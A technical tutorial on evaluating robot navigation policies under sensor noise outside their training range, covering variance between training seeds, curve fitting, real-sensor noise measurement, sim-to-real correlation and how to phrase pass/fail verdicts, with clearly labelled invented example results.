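Suppose the success rate p is 70% and the standard deviation τ between trained policies is 10 points. Testing one policy for 500 episodes gives a standard error of 10.2 points, and increasing the test to 50,000 episodes lowers it only to 10.0 points. Testing five policies for 100 episodes each lowers it to 4.9 points with the same 500 episodes in total.

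The next table shows invented results for five training seeds of the example robot, with 100 episodes per seed at each noise level. It gives two 95% intervals for the success rate at each level. One pools all 500 episodes. The other uses only the five seeds' success rates and equals their mean ± 2.78 s/√5, where s is their standard deviation and 2.78 is the t multiplier for five values.

| σ | Success rates of the five seeds | Mean | Interval from pooled episodes | Interval from seeds |
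|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 84, 82, 80, 78, 76% | 80% | 76–83% | 76–84% |
| 0.20 m | 78, 74, 71, 69, 58% | 70% | 66–74% | 61–79% |

At 0.10 m the intervals nearly agree, because the seeds differ no more than expected by chance. At 0.20 m the pooled interval is less than half as wide as it should be for a claim about the training method. With three seeds the multiplier rises to 4.30, and intervals can become so wide that they are almost useless. For example, the room-camera system VINE had a collision rate of 64.8 ± 38.5% over three seeds.

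Training doesn't directly shape behavior beyond the training range, so policies trained from different seeds may behave alike within that range but differently outside it. Suppose one network locates a wall by averaging three neighboring beams, and another uses the shortest of the three. Noise makes the shortest reading too short by about 0.85σ on average. In training this bias never exceeds 8.5 cm, and the second network can learn to correct for it. At σ = 0.20 m the bias is 17 cm, and a robot running the second network may stop at a doorway that it would drive through with the first.

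The published evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) retrained its best robot-arm policies with two more seeds each and ran 12 trials per seed. About 90% of the new scores differed from the original by less than 2%, and none by more than 6%. These were mostly tests of tasks the policies had been trained for.

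More recent results outside the training conditions vary more. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) trained five ordinary networks for a simulated pushing task and tested them on object orientations absent from training. Their error increased by 4.5° for one seed and by 15.2° for another. Of five networks built to treat all orientations alike, four showed almost no increase in error, and the fifth's error fell by 3.8°. A network's design can therefore reduce both the average increase in error and its variation between seeds.

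Results can also differ widely between seeds in fairly ordinary conditions. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several kinds of policy to put a ball in a basket with a real robot arm. With 100 demonstrations, one seed of Diffusion Policy succeeded in 0 of 20 attempts and another in 6 of 10. The lighting in the tests differed from that in the demonstrations, which may have contributed to the gap. A study that trained only one of these seeds would have reached a very different conclusion about the method depending on which one it trained.

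*Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* trained each network only once, so its 500 episodes per condition can't show how much results vary between training runs. FLYNN-LiDAR succeeded in 73.4% of episodes with the left camera off and 91.6% with the right camera off. This difference is too large to be explained by random variation between episodes, but it might be due to randomness in training. MobileNet had the opposite weakness, succeeding in 85.4% of episodes with the left camera off and 62.6% with the right camera off. The researchers acknowledge that the cause is unresolved. Training each network with five seeds would show whether the weak side changes from run to run.

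Few studies compare the spread across seeds at the highest noise level used in training with the spread at twice that level. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained policies for simulated bodies at a noise level of 0.2 and tested them at 0.4, averaging over 12 training and 20 testing seeds. Performance fell less than it did for policies trained without noise. The average supports a claim about the method, but it doesn't show whether all 12 policies held up or a few collapsed. A report should therefore show a separate curve for every seed.

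### Many levels and one curve

Testing eight noise levels, including zero, gives seven comparisons with the noise-free baseline. If noise had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level would be 30%. The Bonferroni correction keeps that chance to at most 5% but can make real differences harder to detect. In *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, FLYNN-LiDAR's lead over the best other network when the cameras failed after four seconds had a p-value of 0.0097 before correction for 12 tests and 0.117 after.

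Fitting one curve to all levels uses the data better, because neighboring levels support each other. A monotone fit assumes only that success never rises with noise. If the example robot succeeds in 74% of episodes at 0.15 m and 76% at 0.20 m, with equal numbers of episodes, the fit assigns 75% to both. A logistic fit makes a stronger assumption,

ln(S/(1 − S)) = a − bσ,

which means that each additional 0.10 m of noise divides the odds of success by the same factor. It needs only two parameters and gives an estimate for any noise level, such as the σ at which success falls to 80%.

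The logistic curve assumes that equal increases in noise divide the odds of success by the same factor, which can be wrong. The example robot's success rate falls from 95% to 80% over the first 0.10 m of noise, which divides its odds by 4.75, and from 80% to 70% over the next 0.10 m, which divides them by only 1.7. A logistic curve also falls towards zero at high noise, while a policy that could ignore its lidar might level off at the blind policy's 20%. The tester should plot the measured rates and their intervals over the fitted curve, and should not rely on the fit where it falls outside the intervals.

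Real curves can also rise before they fall. The drone policy that Joshi and colleagues trained with 1.0 m of noise almost never succeeded without noise but succeeded in 50% of episodes at 0.3 m. A monotone fit to those two points would give about 25% for both and hide the policy's most important weakness, its failure without noise. Another reversal, in *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR*, could easily be due to chance, with 250 episodes per point. MobileNet succeeded in 58.0% of episodes when the cameras failed at the start and in 52.8% when they failed two seconds later, although it had received more information.

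Even a statistically significant fitted slope can hide a peak. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* fitted logistic curves to success against the amount of training data. For the SmolVLA policy, the odds of success rose by an estimated 61% with each doubling of the data, with an interval of 21% to 114%. But the measured success rates rose from 5% to 10% to 53%, then fell to 35% and ended at 38%. The drop after the third value came mainly from episodes in which the arm never started moving. Recording how episodes fail can therefore help explain a drop that the fitted curve doesn't show.

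The fit also has to account for the noise levels sharing the same routes, because one hard doorway can cause failures at all eight levels. A simple way is to redraw routes at random with replacement, keeping each route's eight outcomes together, then refit the curve and repeat this a thousand times. The middle 95% of the refitted curves form an interval around the original one. For a claim about the training method, the tester also redraws the training seeds, although five seeds give only a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds.

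For the example robot, testing five policies, each trained with a different seed, on the same 500 routes at eight noise levels takes 20,000 episodes. At one second per episode, that is about five and a half hours, so training the five policies will probably take longer than testing them.

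## Checking the simulated result on a real robot

Every success rate in a simulated sweep depends on a noise model that a real sensor matches only roughly. The tester therefore has to measure the real sensor's errors, find which simulated noise level they correspond to, and repeat a few of the tests on the robot.

### Measuring the sensor

Each reading rₜ in the wall recording described earlier has an error eₜ = rₜ − d, where d is the true distance. Four estimates summarize each beam's errors.

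| Property | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Bias | b = the mean of eₜ |
| Spread | s = the standard deviation of eₜ |
| Time correlation | ρ = Σ(eₜ − b)(eₜ₊₁ − b) / Σ(eₜ − b)² |
| Dropout | The share of missing scans and the average length of a gap |

At ten scans a second, a five-minute recording contains 3,000 scans. If the errors are independent and s is 0.15 m, the estimated bias has a standard error of 0.3 cm. If ρ = 0.9, the 3,000 scans are only as informative about the bias as about 160 independent ones, and the standard error rises to 1.2 cm. Any error in the tape measurement shifts the estimated bias by the same amount, and a longer recording doesn't reduce that shift.

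Suppose the example robot's sensor errors in the dusty hall have a spread of 0.15 m and ρ = 0.5. The curve was simulated with independent noise, so its 75% success rate at 0.15 m would be too optimistic. For a policy that in effect averages ten readings, these correlated errors do as much harm as independent noise of 0.24 m. Interpolating between the invented results gives a success rate of about 63% at that noise level.

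The tester rarely knows how many readings a policy averages, so it is safer to rerun the simulation with the measured bias, spread, correlation and gaps. The tester can instead add the recorded errors to the simulated readings, in stretches of several seconds to preserve the correlation.

A parked robot doesn't show the errors that movement causes, so the tester should also take recordings while the policy drives. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) checked a small wheeled robot's position estimate against tape measurements in 45 tests. The error averaged about 40 cm with the wheels and motion sensors, and 7 cm with a lidar. The robot's constant stopping and starting had made the errors accumulate, so the researchers enlarged its turns from 10° to 30° to reduce the number of stops. A policy that stops often can therefore have a worse position estimate than a smoother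 one on the same robot.

### Why depth-camera error grows with the square of distance

Many depth cameras, including Intel's RealSense D435, compare the images from two lenses. A point at distance z appears shifted between the images by p = fB/z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. If the camera misjudges this shift with a standard deviation of σₚ, the error in distance is approximately

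σ_z = z² σₚ / (fB).

With f = 600 pixels, B = 5 cm and σₚ = 0.3 pixels, this gives σ_z = 0.01z² (with z in meters), which is 1 cm at 1 m, 4 cm at 2 m and 16 cm at 4 m. A tester who measured 4 cm at 2 m and used it everywhere would test with four times the real error for obstacles 1 m away and only a quarter of it at 4 m, where the robot plans its route.

Recordings at several distances show whether a camera follows this rule. If the spread divided by z² stays about the same, the tester can write the noise as σ = kz² and raise k from one noise level to the next. A lidar that times its light pulses doesn't follow this formula and needs its own measurements.

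### A failure that started before the networks

Tan and Lam tested a navigation system with this kind of depth noise in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026). A fixed formula turns the depth image into an overhead obstacle map. Small learned networks then pick a nearby target in the color image, estimate where a route to it should run on the map, and generate the route. Training adjusts 0.58 million parameters, compared with 135.7 million in NavDP, which learns these steps end to end.

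The researchers first simulated the D435 camera's noise with a simplified model based on published measurements. Over 6,060 simulated episodes without filtering, the small system maintained its success rate in all four sets of scenes. The success rate of ViPlanner, another learned planner, fell from 81.4% to 25.6% in one set, so realistic camera noise can make a system fail in most episodes.

In a separate test on 101 episodes, they added artificial faults. The table shows how much of its clean success rate each system kept.

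| Depth fault | Small system | NavDP |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.02z² | 100% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.05z² | 19% | 92% |
| σ = 0.05z² with a 3×3 median filter | 100% | 92% |
| 30% of depth values missing | 91% | 61% |

The collapse at 0.05z² is far too large to be due to chance. Tan and Lam attribute it to the map formula. The formula could, for example, mark bare floor as obstacles. With a camera 0.5 m above the floor, noise of 0.05z² shifts the measured height of a floor point 4 m away by about 10 cm.

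A 3×3 median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels in the block around it. On a flat surface with independent Gaussian errors, this reduces the standard deviation to about 41% of its original value, so 0.05z² becomes roughly 0.02z², a level the system had already handled without loss. But a real stereo camera matches small patches of the image, so neighboring pixels tend to share errors, and the filter would remove less of the noise. A recording from the real camera would show how much the filter removes in practice.

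Whether this failure counts as the policy's depends on whether the policy includes the map formula. The filter restored success without changing any network, which supports blaming the formula, but networks trained on speckled maps might also have coped. The distinction hardly matters to a buyer, because the robot runs the whole pipeline and a false obstacle blocks it either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to choose between adding a filter and retraining. The tester should therefore test the pipeline as the robot will run it, then change one part at a time to find the cause. If the developer then adds a filter, the tester should repeat the sweep on the new pipeline.

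Tan and Lam also drove a real robot with a D435i camera through offices, corridors and outdoor spaces. They describe these runs but don't count successes, so we can't tell how close the real camera's noise comes to the level at which the system failed.

### Comparing sensor noise with other disturbances

Sensor noise is only one difference between a simulator and a robot. *NavRL++* measured the effects of several differences separately by testing a policy trained without disturbances among moving obstacles, with only one disturbance turned on at a time.

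| Disturbance | Basis for its size | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | "Empirically determined", no values given | About 1–3 points |
| Missed moving obstacles | Cautious estimate of real detection failures | More than 5 points |
| Delayed inputs | Measured delays | About 1–3 points |
| Delayed commands | Estimated communication delays | About 1–3 points |
| Faster or slower response to commands | Range meant to cover many robots | About 1–3 points |
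| All of these together | – | More than 10 points, and over 15 in the densest scenes |

Sensor noise lowered the success rate only slightly, but it reduced the smoothness of the robot's motion more than any other single disturbance did. With all disturbances together, the average change in velocity per second was about 2.5 times as large as without them. On a real robot, such jerky motion could worsen the position estimate.

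The researchers then continued training with all the disturbances, at a quarter of the original learning rate. The network with a two-second history improved almost entirely among moving obstacles, where its success rate in the densest scenes rose from 76.5% to 84.0%. Without moving obstacles, it had already succeeded in over 99% of trials. The network without a history did worse on average, almost entirely because it succeeded less often in scenes without moving obstacles. At medium density, its success rate fell from 99.4% to 68.9% in those scenes, but only from 86.3% to 85.8% among moving obstacles. Training against disturbances can therefore damage a skill the policy already had, though the researchers don't explain why it did so here.

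Before using real robots, the researchers tested the fine-tuned policy in a second simulator with different physics and sensor models. They ran 100 trials at each of three densities of moving obstacles. The policy succeeded in 94%, 85% and 81% of them, close to the 92%, 88% and 84% in the first simulator. This is an easy way to catch a policy that relies on a quirk of one simulator.

The same policy then flew a drone and steered a four-legged robot past pedestrians. The paper gives no success counts for these runs. The robots also used a safety shield, which replaces commands that would lead to a collision, so the runs show what the policy and the shield can do together. A tester who uses a shield should record how often it replaces a command.

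### Adding noise to a real robot's readings

To test stronger noise on the robot, software can add artificial errors to the real sensor readings before they reach the policy, as in the drone flights by Joshi and colleagues. The robot then moves with its real delays and momentum, and the tester can set the noise level instead of waiting for conditions such as dust.

The sensor's own noise counts towards the total. If the example robot's lidar already has independent noise of 0.05 m, reaching a total of 0.20 m requires adding √(0.20² − 0.05²) = 0.19 m. The added noise should enter at the same point as in the simulation.

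The emergency stop must use unaltered readings, preferably from a separate sensor such as a bumper. Soft obstacles, a person with a stop button and a limit on collisions reduce the risk further. Kadian and colleagues used cardboard obstacles, had a person watch every run and ended an episode after 40 collisions. A lower top speed also helps, but it gives the policy more readings per meter, so the simulated runs used for comparison need the same speed limit. They also need the same emergency stop, and the tester has to count emergency stops the same way in simulation and on the robot.

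Tests on a real robot are slow. Kadian and colleagues' 405 real runs took 40.5 hours, or about six minutes each, while the simulated versions took less than a minute in total. At that pace, 20 runs of the example robot at each of three noise levels would take about six hours. Useful levels would be no added noise, the highest level used in training, and a level where simulated performance drops steeply.

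If 14 of 20 runs on the robot succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 48–85%, which is too wide to confirm a simulated rate of 70% precisely. Twenty runs can still reveal a serious error in the simulation. If the true rate were 70%, nine or fewer successes would occur in only 1.7% of 20-run tests.

### How well simulation predicts reality

Kadian and colleagues tested nine navigation policies in a real room and in a 3D scan of it, with identical starts and goals. They then calculated the correlation between the simulated and real results, which is 1 if the results plotted against each other lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if the simulated results don't help predict the real ones. With the simulator settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation was 0.18 for success and 0.60 for SPL (success weighted by path length). Nearly all the policies succeeded almost every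 time in simulation, where they could slide along walls, while the real robot stopped on contact.

The researchers tried sliding on and off at eleven levels of movement noise, 22 combinations in all. The best combination, with no sliding and no movement noise, raised the correlations to 0.844 and 0.875. The lack of noise was surprising because the noise model came from measurements of the same type of robot. The researchers suspect that the model didn't match the conditions in their room. Noise measured in one place can therefore make a simulation less predictive of results in another.

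The 0.844 figure is probably a little too high because the researchers chose the settings that best fitted these nine policies. The 95% interval is also wide, from about 0.41 to 0.97, because there are so few policies.

Later studies often report higher correlations, but mostly for robot arms. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. *DREAM* (2026) reports 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks with three policies each. With only three policies, unrelated results would reach 0.98 about 6% of the time, so these correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The simulation ranked the policies correctly, but its success rates were mostly 7 to 14 points below the real ones. *X2Real* (2026) compared one policy across eight tasks and found a correlation of 0.96 for general tasks but 0.74 for all eight.

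Evidence from navigation is more mixed. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (2026) tested warehouse robots in a real facility and an approximate copy of it. A model trained only on ordinary simulated images fell from 72.0% success in the copy to 54.8% in the facility, while a version trained on more photorealistic images didn't drop. The researchers consider the models' ranking comparable between the two settings, but not their success rates. In *NavGSim* (2026), a model trained in a simulator with poor image quality lost 81% of its performance in the real world. However, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites 2022 work suggesting that a simpler simulation can improve transfer to real navigation.

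The most relevant result for a noise test comes from *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026), which ranked five robot-arm policies in three simulators and in reality under several kinds of disturbance. One simulator matched the real ranking perfectly when the researchers reworded the instructions, but its rank correlation was zero when they changed the images, for example with blur or different lighting. The other two reached 0.70 and 0.60 for image changes. These figures are rough, because the study used only five policies and five real attempts per policy, task and disturbance. But they show that good agreement with clean sensors doesn't guarantee agreement with noisy ones, so the simulated and real results also need to be compared at the raised noise levels.

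### Noticing when the noise leaves the tested range

Danesh and colleagues propose a check to run before deployment. They recorded ten runs of the real robot under a safe default policy and measured how strongly several networks disagreed about the value of the robot's actions. They had trained these networks to disagree on data from just outside the familiar range. They set a threshold using familiar simulated runs, and disagreement above it blocked deployment. The check won't catch a sensor that gets worse after deployment, such as a lens that gets dirty a month later, unless someone repeats the check.

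The example robot could measure its lidar noise whenever it stands still. If nothing around it moves, the true distances stay the same, so any variation between scans is noise. Ten scans of 20 beams take one second and estimate the σ of independent noise to within about 5%. If the tests covered σ up to 0.20 m, an alarm triggered by an estimate of 0.18 m would leave a small margin below that limit and would rarely go off in the dusty hall, where σ is 0.15 m.

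This monitor would miss time-correlated noise. With ρ = 0.9, errors change so slowly that their spread over ten scans is only about 55% of the true spread. Noise of 0.30 m would measure about 0.165 m and trigger no alarm. Longer recordings, for example while the robot charges overnight, would reveal the noise.

A constant bias doesn't show up in the variation in readings, so the robot needs a known distance for comparison. A charging dock at a fixed place in front of a wall provides one every time the robot returns. Disagreement between the lidar and another sensor can also reveal a bias, unless both make the same error. To measure dropout, the robot only has to count missing scans and time the gaps.

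The robot's response to an alarm also needs testing. Slowing down doesn't help against a sensor bias, and stopping in a doorway may block people. The tester can rerun the simulated sweep with the monitor switched on and count how often the monitor stops a robot that would have arrived and how often it misses one that is about to crash.

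## Reading the curve and stating the verdict

After the last episode, the tester must turn a table of success, collision and timeout rates into a statement about the policy. The example robot now goes through one complete test. All its results are invented and describe a better policy than the one in the earlier calculations.

Before the test, the buyer set a minimum success rate of 85% and a maximum collision rate of 10%. One policy, from one training seed, drives 500 simulated routes of 20 m at each noise level. An episode succeeds if the robot comes within 1.2 m of the goal in 120 seconds. Any contact ends the episode and counts as a collision. The noise is independent and Gaussian, as in training, where σ went up to 0.10 m. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals in parentheses.

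| σ | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 95% (93–97%) | 3% (1.8–4.9%) | 2% | Pass |
| 0.05 m | 95% (93–97%) | 3% (1.8–4.9%) | 2% | Pass |
| 0.10 m | 94% (92–96%) | 4% (2.6–6.1%) | 2% | Pass |
| 0.15 m | 92% (89–94%) | 5% (3.4–7.3%) | 3% | Pass |
| 0.20 m | 86% (83–89%) | 8% (5.9–10.7%) | 6% | Undecided |
| 0.30 m | 61% (57–65%) | 14% (11.2–17.3%) | 25% | Fail |
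| 0.40 m | 38% (34–42%) | 12% (9.4–15.1%) | 50% | Fail |
| 0.80 m | 9% (7–12%) | 6% (4.2–8.4%) | 85% | Fail |

Simulators often run many copies of a scene at once and restart each copy when its episode ends. A tester who counts every episode that finishes within a fixed time overstates the crash rate in such a table, because a crash may take seconds and a timeout takes two minutes. *TASC* (2026), which tests a service robot among pedestrians, avoids this by running 10,000 copies and counting only the first episode of each.

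### Pass, fail or undecided

A noise level passes if both limits hold at the unfavorable ends of the intervals. It fails if even the favorable end of either interval misses its limit. At 0.15 m, success is at least 89% and collisions are at most 7.3%, so the policy passes at 1.5 times the highest noise level used in training. At 0.20 m, the measured success rate of 86% and collision rate of 8% meet both limits, but the true rates could be as bad as 83% and 10.7%, so the report should call this level undecided.

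More episodes could settle whether the policy passes. If the measured rates stayed the same, about 870 episodes would be enough for the collision limit, but the success limit would take about 4,900 because the measured 86% is so close to the 85% limit. Even with 4,900 episodes, a policy with a true success rate of exactly 86% would pass only about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 9,800 episodes, which would run in less than three hours in simulation at one second each. These episodes should form a new test, with their number fixed in advance.

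The tester reads the table upward from zero noise and stops at the first level that doesn't pass. This method needs no correction for testing eight levels, because the limit can be too high only if the first level at which the policy truly misses a requirement passes by luck. The chance of that is at most about 2.5%. Taking the highest passing level anywhere in the table would give the policy several chances to pass by luck.

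### Fewer collisions at the highest noise levels

Above 0.30 m the collision rate falls from 14% to 12% and then to 6%, while timeouts rise from 25% to 85%. *TASC* describes the timeout rate as the standard proxy for freezing, and a robot that freezes has little chance to hit anything. Among the episodes that ended before the time limit, the share that ended in a collision keeps rising:

| σ | Ended before the limit | Of these, collisions |
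|---|---|---|
| 0.20 m | 94% | 9% |
| 0.30 m | 75% | 19% |
| 0.40 m | 50% | 24% |
| 0.80 m | 15% | 40% |

A buyer who set only a collision limit would have rejected the robot at 0.30 m of noise and accepted it at 0.80 m, where it almost never reaches its goal.

### How much of the loss comes from extrapolation

Matched-noise policies, also tested on 500 episodes each, succeed in 90% of them at 0.20 m and 70% at 0.40 m. At 0.20 m, the tested policy is 9 points below its noise-free result. The matched-noise policy is 5 points below that same result, so the extrapolation gap is 4 points. If the two policies drove separate routes, the 95% interval for this gap is about 0 to 8 points, so the gap may be close to zero. At 0.40 m, the tested policy is 57 points below its noise-free result. The extrapolation gap accounts for 32 of those points (95% interval 26 to 38), and the other 25 are lost even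 with matched training.

Retraining can therefore recover much more at 0.40 m, but the buyer benefits more from the 4 points at 0.20 m, because a measured 90% (87–92%) would meet the success limit there. At 0.40 m, 70% would still fail. To use the robot at that noise level, the buyer probably needs a better lidar or a policy that drives more slowly.

### One number for a whole curve

Papers often reduce a degradation curve to one number to rank policies. A hypothetical policy B succeeds in 80, 80, 79, 78, 76, 70, 62 and 35% of episodes at the same eight noise levels as the tested policy, A. B is worse than A up to 0.20 m and better from 0.30 m on.

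| Summary number | A | B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest level that passes | 0.15 m | None | A |
| Level at half the noise-free success rate | 0.36 m | 0.73 m | B |
| Average success from 0 to 0.40 m | 77% | 74% | A |
| Average success from 0 to 0.80 m | 50% | 61% | B |
| Relative drop at 0.20 m | 9% | 5% | B |

The half-success level favors B partly because B starts lower, so it only has to stay above 40% while A has to stay above 47.5%. Neither success rate would be useful to this buyer.

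The averages are areas under the curve, divided by the width of the range. Extending the upper limit of the range from 0.40 to 0.80 m changes the winner, although the curve over half of the longer range is a straight line between two tested levels. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) also divides the area by the accuracy without disturbances, to compare classifiers that start at different accuracies. This second division would put B ahead even from 0 to 0.40 m, by 93% to 81%, because it removes A's advantage at low noise.

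McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count the area under the curve only up to the point where performance falls below a required minimum. They argue that differences below the minimum are irrelevant if nobody would use the system there. With a minimum of 85%, A's area ends just above 0.20 m and B scores zero. In their experiment on image classifiers facing disturbances chosen to cause errors, training against larger disturbances raised this score only up to a point. Past that point, the training improved performance only where it was still below the minimum, and reduced it where it was above. The score uses measured rates, so it would include the undecided 0.20 m level in A's area unless the tester enters the lower interval bounds instead.

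A relative drop doesn't show the starting success rate. Jiang and colleagues, who score agents this way, warn that the score saturates for agents that barely work to begin with. For example, a policy that succeeds in 4% of episodes with or without noise keeps 100% of its performance. A "10% drop" from 80% is also ambiguous, because it could mean a relative drop to 72% or a drop of 10 percentage points to 70%.

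Rescaling can reverse a ranking. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) added Gaussian noise to the inputs of networks trained on five data sets and fitted an S-shaped curve to the growth of each network's error. Their index stretches every curve to run from 0 to 1, then measures the portion of the noise range where one curve lies below another. The network that predicts cancer deaths ranked first, scoring 0.99 out of 1, and the one that detects heart disease ranked fourth, scoring 0.28. But the cancer network's error bound had doubled at a noise level of 0.05, whereas the heart disease network's had not quite doubled at 1.0. The index does not reflect this difference because it compares only when each curve rises within its own range, not how far it rises.

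Reporting a single noise level is no safer, because the ranking of policies can change with the noise level. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) compared four training methods for image classifiers under disturbances designed to cause errors. One method had the lowest error (38%) at the smallest disturbance and the highest (92%) at the largest. The curves of the two PPO policies tested by Wisniewski and colleagues cross in the same way. Of 22 publications that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 reported only one disturbance size.

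The highest noise level at which the policy passes is the most useful single number for a buyer, because it is based on the buyer's own requirement. It doesn't show how the policy fails above that level, so the full curve should appear next to it.

### What each shape allows a tester to say

If the success rate never rises as noise increases, the rate at an untested noise level lies between the rates at the tested levels on either side, apart from sampling error. A large drop between those two levels leaves a wide range of possible rates.

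On a plateau, success between two tested noise levels is easy to estimate. Policy A's success rate is 94% at 0.10 m and 92% at 0.15 m, so a tester can safely put it at about 93% in between. A plateau supports no claim beyond the last tested level. If the test had stopped at 0.15 m, A would have looked the same as a policy that still drives well at 0.80 m. Measured rates are also a better guide to flatness than a fitted curve. In the cancer data of Levene and Harris, the fitted "knee", which is meant to mark the end of the flat part, lies where the error bound is already almost 18 times the noise-free error.

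When success declines gradually, a straight line between neighboring noise levels gives a reasonable estimate of the success rate between them. *Long-Range Indoor Navigation with PRM-RL* (2019) reports a gradual decline for a system that combines a route map with a learned local driving policy. Its performance fell by 28% as lidar noise rose to about 1 m, while two versions with classical local planners dropped to roughly 1% success by 0.75 m. Extending the line past the last tested level is much riskier. A line through A's results at 0.10 and 0.15 m predicts 86% success at 0.30 m, but the measured rate is 61%.

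A sudden drop makes it hard to tell exactly where the policy fails. At 0.25 m, A's success rate could be anywhere from 61% to 86%, so the tester can only say that the policy stops meeting the requirement at some noise level above 0.15 m and at or below 0.30 m. Testing more levels in that range would narrow it. The position of the drop can also suggest its cause. In two of the data sets studied by Risse and colleagues, the curve bent close to the disturbance size used in training, which they read as a possible sign of overfitting to that size. A's steep drop starts at about twice the largest noise level used in training, so its position doesn't suggest this kind of overfitting.

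Collisions need separate attention because A's collision rate rises and then falls. The rate may peak between tested levels, for example at 0.35 m, and that peak could be well above 14%.

Some success curves also rise before they fall. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), a language model had to open a mechanical puzzle using reports of the puzzle's state. It succeeded in 23.3% of attempts with correct reports and about 2.85 times as often when each reported state had a 40% chance of being wrong. Success declined at higher error rates. According to the paper, the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. In *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration* (2023), a policy that pushes objects into place also seemed to do slightly better with some independent noise than with none, perhaps because varied readings triggered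 useful behavior.

When the curve peaks at an intermediate noise level, the rule about neighboring levels no longer holds, and "works up to σ" is no longer an accurate verdict. The verdict on such a policy, like the drone policy that Joshi and colleagues trained with 1.0 m of noise, has to state both a lower and an upper noise limit. The tester should add noise levels around the peak before relying on either limit.

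### Writing the verdict

For policy A, the verdict could read as follows:

> We tested one policy, from one training seed, in simulation on 500 indoor routes of 20 m at each of eight noise levels. Its training used independent Gaussian lidar noise of up to 0.10 m. With the same kind of noise at 0.15 m, it reached the goal in 92% of episodes (95% interval 89–94%) and collided in 5% (3.4–7.3%). This meets the requirement of at least 85% success and at most 10% collisions. At 0.20 m the result is undecided. At 0.30 m and above the policy fails, increasingly by stopping until time runs out. We did not test biased, time-correlated or missing readings, other training seeds or a real robot.

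The last sentence matters most for the dusty hall, where the lidar's errors have a spread of 0.15 m but are correlated over time. They do as much harm as independent noise of about 0.24 m, by the earlier estimate, and a straight line through A's results gives 76% success at that level. A buyer who read only "passes at 0.15 m" would put the robot in a hall where it probably misses the requirement.

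The verdict also has to name the kind of noise, because the robot hand of Pei and colleagues coped with stronger noise but, in one task, not with large constant offsets. It has to name the task because tolerance can differ between tasks learned in the same way. In *Play2Perfect* (2026), policies for four assembly tasks were trained with position errors of 1 cm and rotation errors of 5°. They tolerated larger errors, but the policy for screwing on a table leg was the most sensitive.

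Saying only that "the policy is robust to sensor noise" leaves all of this out. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (2026) makes nearly the same claim. The paper added Gaussian noise to a robot arm's state readings and reports success over 2,000 training episodes. In the last 400, success was 98.7% without noise, 62.0% at σ = 0.1 and 32.8% at σ = 0.2. The paper calls the results at both noise levels good and writes that they prove the model's robustness, but at σ = 0.2 the arm failed about two times in three, which few buyers would accept. The policy also seems to have been learning under the same noise, in which case the figures don't measure how well it handles more noise than it was trained on.

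Feng and colleagues limit their robustness claim for *Embodied-Navigator* to the conditions they tested. They write that success fell by 2.8 points at σ = 0.2 "under the tested multiplicative-noise protocol", and conclude that the system is robust to moderate errors in waypoint depth. They report that these errors average 16%, and list conditions that could do more harm, including severe depth errors, drift in the position estimate and very busy surroundings.

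Their wording makes clear that the noise changed only the depth of the chosen destination. At 3 m, an average error moves that destination by about half a meter, but the camera images stay clean, and the robot can correct its course at the next step. The noise therefore resembles an error in movement more than a noisy sensor, and the test wouldn't support a claim about a robot that builds its obstacle map from the same noisy depth. Their 100 trials on a real robot used a depth camera, and 60% succeeded, but these trials tested the complete system and can't isolate the effect of depth errors.

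### After retraining

Suppose the developer reads the verdict and retrains policy A with noise of up to 0.20 m. A pass at 0.15 m, the best extrapolation result in the first test, would now show only that the policy works inside its training range. The 0.30 m level is still outside that range, but the developer knows the old policy failed there and may have chosen the new training with that failure in mind.

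The next extrapolation test therefore needs new routes and either new noise levels above 0.20 m, such as 0.25 and 0.35 m, or a new kind of noise.

The test should keep the old noise levels to check what retraining has made worse. Jiang and colleagues raised the strength of the depth faults used in training from 0.6 to 0.8 and of the color faults from 0.6 to 0.9. The agent's average retention under depth faults rose from 72% to 75%, but its success rate under Gaussian depth noise fell from 59% to 42%.
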